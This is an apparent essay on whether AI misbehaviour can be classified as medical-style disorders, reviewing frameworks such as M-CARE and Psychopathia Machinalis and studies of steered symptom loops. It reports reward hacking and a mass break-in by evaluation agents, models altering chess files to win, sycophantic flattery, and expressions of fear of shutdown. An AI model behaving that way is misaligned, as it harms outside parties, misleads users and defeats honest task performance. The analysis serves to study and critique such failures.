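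Hägele and colleagues also studied older models. They did their research in the summer of 2025, before the models in the AI Security Institute's September 2026 simulations existed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. "Industrial accident" poorly describes such a sustained joint effort. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, so the attack may be an example of the reward hacking that Hägele and colleagues expected to remain a problem. One incident cannot establish which kind of failure is more common, but it shows that many agents can persist in the same misconduct long enough to do damage outside a test.

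## Classifying misbehaviour in AI models as disorders

Knowing whether a model's failures are consistent or scattered does not tell a developer what causes them. Doctors had a similar problem with fevers in the seventeenth century, when Thomas Sydenham classified them by their course. Under his system, an intermittent fever was one kind of illness whether the patient had malaria, typhoid or an infected heart valve, which need different treatments. After Rudolf Virchow published his work on diseased cells in 1858, doctors began to classify diseases by what had gone wrong in the body.

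Some researchers want a similar classification for AI, with named disorders, diagnoses and treatments. Calling a behaviour a disorder requires some idea of the healthy state, and the proposals differ on what that is.

### Twenty case reports

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the medical case report to AI models. It separates a system's core (its trained weights) from its shell (its instructions and surroundings). Each report describes both, along with other possible diagnoses, possible treatments and the model's own account of its behaviour. *M-CARE* also grades evidence from level 1 (an anecdote or the model's own account) to level 4 (an experiment that another group has repeated).

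He has written up 20 cases and sorts them by mechanism instead of symptom:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Training for human approval | An agent never asks what an ambiguous instruction means |
| Instructions that override trained tendencies | A model told that it is a merchant ignores 540 signals to the contrary |
| Context and memory | An agent stays confident while it loses track of earlier material |
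| Identity and plasticity | A model's survival rate in a simulation falls from 95% to 15% when its persona changes |
| Stress, methodology and boundary conditions | Models told to win at chess alter the game's files |

The last class is a collection of edge cases, not a mechanism. Unfortunately it contains the case most like the agent that rewrites tests.

Jeong argues for sorting by mechanism because the same symptom can need different repairs. One model may give false answers because its training data contained errors, and another because its instructions lead it to answer even when it lacks the information. The first needs new training and the second needs new instructions. In his earlier paper, *Model Medicine* (2026), Jeong likewise complains that developers rarely base their fixes on a systematic diagnosis.

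Jeong's own cases give this argument only weak support. Over 30 days, the agent that never asked questions received 76 ambiguous instructions and got 54% of them right. Jeong attributes the failure to ask to training that discouraged the agent from showing uncertainty, and he argues that new instructions can at best relieve a condition caused by training. But in a ten-day trial, adding an instruction about when to ask for clarification eliminated the rework. Although the agent might stop asking if that instruction were removed, a developer who relied on the diagnosis might have started with expensive retraining.

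The agent also reported all these figures itself. It supplied eight of the 20 cases, and Jeong acknowledges that several of its supposed disorders may be aspects of a single one. Only one case has reached level 3, a controlled experiment, and none has reached level 4.

### What the controlled experiment measured

In that experiment, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each chose to cooperate or defect. Each scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Without special instructions, the copies cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Jeong then told one to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to defend carefully. Cooperation fell to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned defecting.

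He expresses the effect of the instructions as an index, which here is |0.95 − 0.20| = 0.75. He reports an index of 0.65 for poker, 0.58 for the bluffing game Avalon, 0.35 for the word game Codenames and 0.10 for chess. He concludes that instructions have less influence when a model has more possible moves and knows the game better.

The ranking is less secure than it looks. In the last three games, the measured changes were almost the same:

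- Avalon: 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22, rescaled to 0.58
- Codenames: 0.76 − 0.54 = 0.22, rescaled to 0.35
- Chess: 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24, rescaled to 0.10

The order of these three games therefore comes from the rescaling. Jeong warns against reading much into the distances between the scores but calls the ranking robust.

The experiment shows that a short instruction can reverse a model's usual behaviour. Whether the result is a disorder depends on the baseline. In such cases, Jeong treats the model's behaviour without instructions as healthy and calls the change pathological if it makes the outcome worse. The two players scored fewer points between them, but the aggressive player won six matches out of ten instead of one, which was the aim of its instructions. Usual behaviour also varies between models. Without instructions, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 52.8% of rounds, and the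 experiment doesn't show whether that is healthy for Llama.

### Health as doing what the designers intended

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) explicitly defines a healthy system as one that reliably keeps to its intended operation, goals and ethical constraints, and a disorder as a persistent departure from these that seriously impairs the system's function, reliability or alignment. This is close to the gap view in medical language, except that the departure must also be persistent and cause serious impairment. The definition therefore has the same difficulty as the gap view in settling whose intentions count.

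*Psychopathia Machinalis* sorts 32 disorders into seven groups, such as failures of knowing, reasoning and valuing, and identifies each disorder by behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. Jeong classes this as a result of training for approval. In *Psychopathia Machinalis* it would presumably be "Parasitic Hyperempathy", in which a system puts a user's comfort before accuracy. An auditor can apply such a label even when nobody knows the cause. But like Sydenham's classification of fevers by their symptoms, this approach can group together cases with different causes.

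In a pilot test, 12 people read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most popular answer. Random choices would have produced about 48%, because the same 12 people determined which answer was most popular. The result is well above chance, but it shows only that people can match the names to the descriptions, not that the disorders exist as separate conditions.

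Some of the incidents were ordinary software faults, even though the framework's definition excludes simple bugs. In 2012, for example, faulty code caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose $440 million in 45 minutes. The possible diagnoses included seeing false patterns and systematically pursuing the opposite of one's goals. Either diagnosis is less informative than saying that the code was faulty.

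### Symptoms that keep one another going

The network theory of psychopathology, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom set out in 2017, defines a mental disorder as a set of symptoms that cause one another, with no reference to designers' intentions. For example, guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt. The person can then stay ill after the original trigger has gone.

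A simple model shows what this requires. Let *g* be guilt and *h* hopelessness, and suppose each depends only on the other's previous value:

*g*_{t+1} = *k* *h*_t and *h*_{t+1} = *k* *g*_t.

If both symptoms start at 1 and *k* is 0.9, they fall to about 0.07 after 25 steps. If *k* is 1, they never fall. So symptoms that influence one another sustain themselves only if the links between them are strong enough.

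Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for such loops in twelve open models. They chose six symptoms of depression and six opposite symptoms of mania, pairing guilt with lack of remorse, for example. For each symptom, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could measure and strengthen.

They then asked the model the same 30 questions about these symptoms in 50 successive rounds. When it answered a question, it could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one, so it couldn't copy its last answer. The researchers strengthened one symptom during the first 25 rounds. Activity spread to related symptoms, and much of it persisted after they stopped. Symptoms of depression mostly activated one another, as did symptoms of mania, while links between the two groups were weaker.

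Lee and colleagues also required the symptoms to cause problems and to resist correction. In simulated social encounters and games, strengthening a negative bias made a model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant. To test resistance, they activated either one symptom or several and then told the model to answer normally. After adjusting for the overall strength of activation, they found that the symptoms subsided less when several were active. Larger models generally followed the corrective instruction better, but activating several symptoms increased resistance more in them than in smaller models.

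An alternative explanation is that the model is only staying consistent with what it has already written. Lee and colleagues reply that a prompt with one symptom is more coherent than a prompt with several, so consistency should make a single symptom harder to correct. Their premise is debatable, because guilt, low mood and hopelessness together describe a depressed speaker more convincingly than guilt alone.

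The loop also ran through the model's written answers. After the steering stopped, only the answers from the previous round maintained the state. A new conversation would have ended it, so this kind of disorder is a property of a conversation more than of a model.

The criterion does not depend on designers' intentions, but it still needs a norm. The network theory can explain why a bad state persists, but calling the state bad requires a separate judgement. If patience, honesty and good humour sustained one another in a model and together made it resist an instruction to be cruel, they would have the same structure as a disorder. The only reason not to diagnose one would be that nobody regards these traits as problems.

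### When a machine's state is evidence about a human disorder

A model that writes like a depressed person may share some process with depressed people, or it may reproduce what its training text contains about them. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose three criteria for telling these apart. The *cause* criterion requires researchers to compare the model with an identical copy that did not have the same experience, and to establish what kind of change occurred and whether it survives a new conversation. The *alternatives* criterion requires them to rule out explanations that involve no shared process. The *correspondence* criterion requires them to show that the results fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

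The example of the third criterion comes from research on rats. Rats that cannot escape electric shocks often fail to escape later shocks that they could avoid. One theory is that they have learned that their actions make no difference. Another is that passivity is the default response to prolonged shocks, and that animals learn to suppress this passivity when they can end the shocks. Both theories predict the same behaviour. To tell the theories apart, researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that were ending their own shocks. These rats later became passive even though they had been able to end the shocks, as only the second theory predicted.

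The most serious alternative explanation for disorder-like behaviour in language models is that they are extrapolating from text. In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher on a human anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and that a relaxation text lowered the score again. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores therefore can't show whether it was in an anxiety-like state or was producing a plausible continuation of the story.

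If training has changed a model's weights, they recommend giving the training material to a copy of the model without that training, as text to read. If the copy behaves the same way, the result is no better evidence of a shared process than a description would be. A similar check would be useful for emergent misalignment, since harmful examples in a prompt can also produce broadly misaligned answers.

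They applied the criteria to 43 published studies:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study. Two language models rated the studies and no human checked their ratings, so individual entries may be wrong. The models disagreed more about the alternatives criterion than about how to classify the studies overall. But no study, including Schulz's own, fully met either of two criteria, and a few errors are unlikely to explain this.

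Even a study that met all three criteria would not show that a machine was ill. Schulz and Scheuber leave aside Wakefield's requirement that a disorder harm whoever has it, and none of their criteria requires the state to be a deficit.

### A harmful system in perfect working order

The strongest objection to describing AI misbehaviour as a disorder is that it implies AI systems are healthy by default. The body often recovers once a doctor removes the cause of a disease, but an AI system may have no good state to recover to. It could also pursue a harmful goal without malfunctioning.

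Suppose a criminal builds an agent to cheat pensioners out of their savings. The agent reasons well, remembers its instructions and never contradicts itself. It has no disorder under the network theory, because it isn't trapped by symptoms. Under the definition in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, it keeps to its designer's goals but breaks ethical constraints. If the designer never intended any such constraints, the definition doesn't settle whether the agent has a disorder.

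Jeong comes closest to this problem when he discusses the altered chess files. He says the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, had the correct mechanism but the wrong target, and compares the case to an autoimmune disease. But an autoimmune disease harms the body that has it, while the only apparent harm from altering the files was to whoever wanted a proper game of chess, not to the models.

A defender can answer that medicine doesn't call a healthy murderer ill either. Boorse in particular separates disease from what is bad. This is a fair defence of the concept of disease, but it means that a developer who found no disorder in a system would still know very little about whether it was safe.

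A better reply is that classifying failures by mechanism can guide repair without any claim about health. An engineer who finds that a false answer comes from the instructions can rewrite them without deciding what a healthy model is like. That seems right, but it leaves little that is distinctively medical, since mechanics also look for causes before they replace parts. The reply also needs evidence that the classes predict which repairs work, which M-CARE does not yet provide. To test this, researchers could give one group of engineers the diagnoses and another only plain descriptions of the same failures, then compare how often each group's repairs succeeded.

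Developers could also describe a model's tendencies without diagnosing a disorder. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes profiles that record, for example, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can sway it. One model might be more accurate than another but more suggestible. A hospital and a games company could make different decisions based on the same profile.

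The case report is the most useful thing to borrow from medicine. Jeong's format requires investigators to record the exact instructions, the quality of the evidence and other possible explanations, all of which are often missing from accounts of AI incidents. The idea of harm caused by treatment is also useful because it prompts developers to check whether training meant to improve a model has made it worse, as happened with GPT-4o.

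The names of the disorders add much less. *Psychopathia Machinalis* uses "Existential Anxiety" for expressions of fear about being shut down, which suggests that the model feels anxious, although the definition does not require any feeling. A developer would find it more useful to have a description of what the model wrote about fearing shutdown, along with the prompt that led to it.
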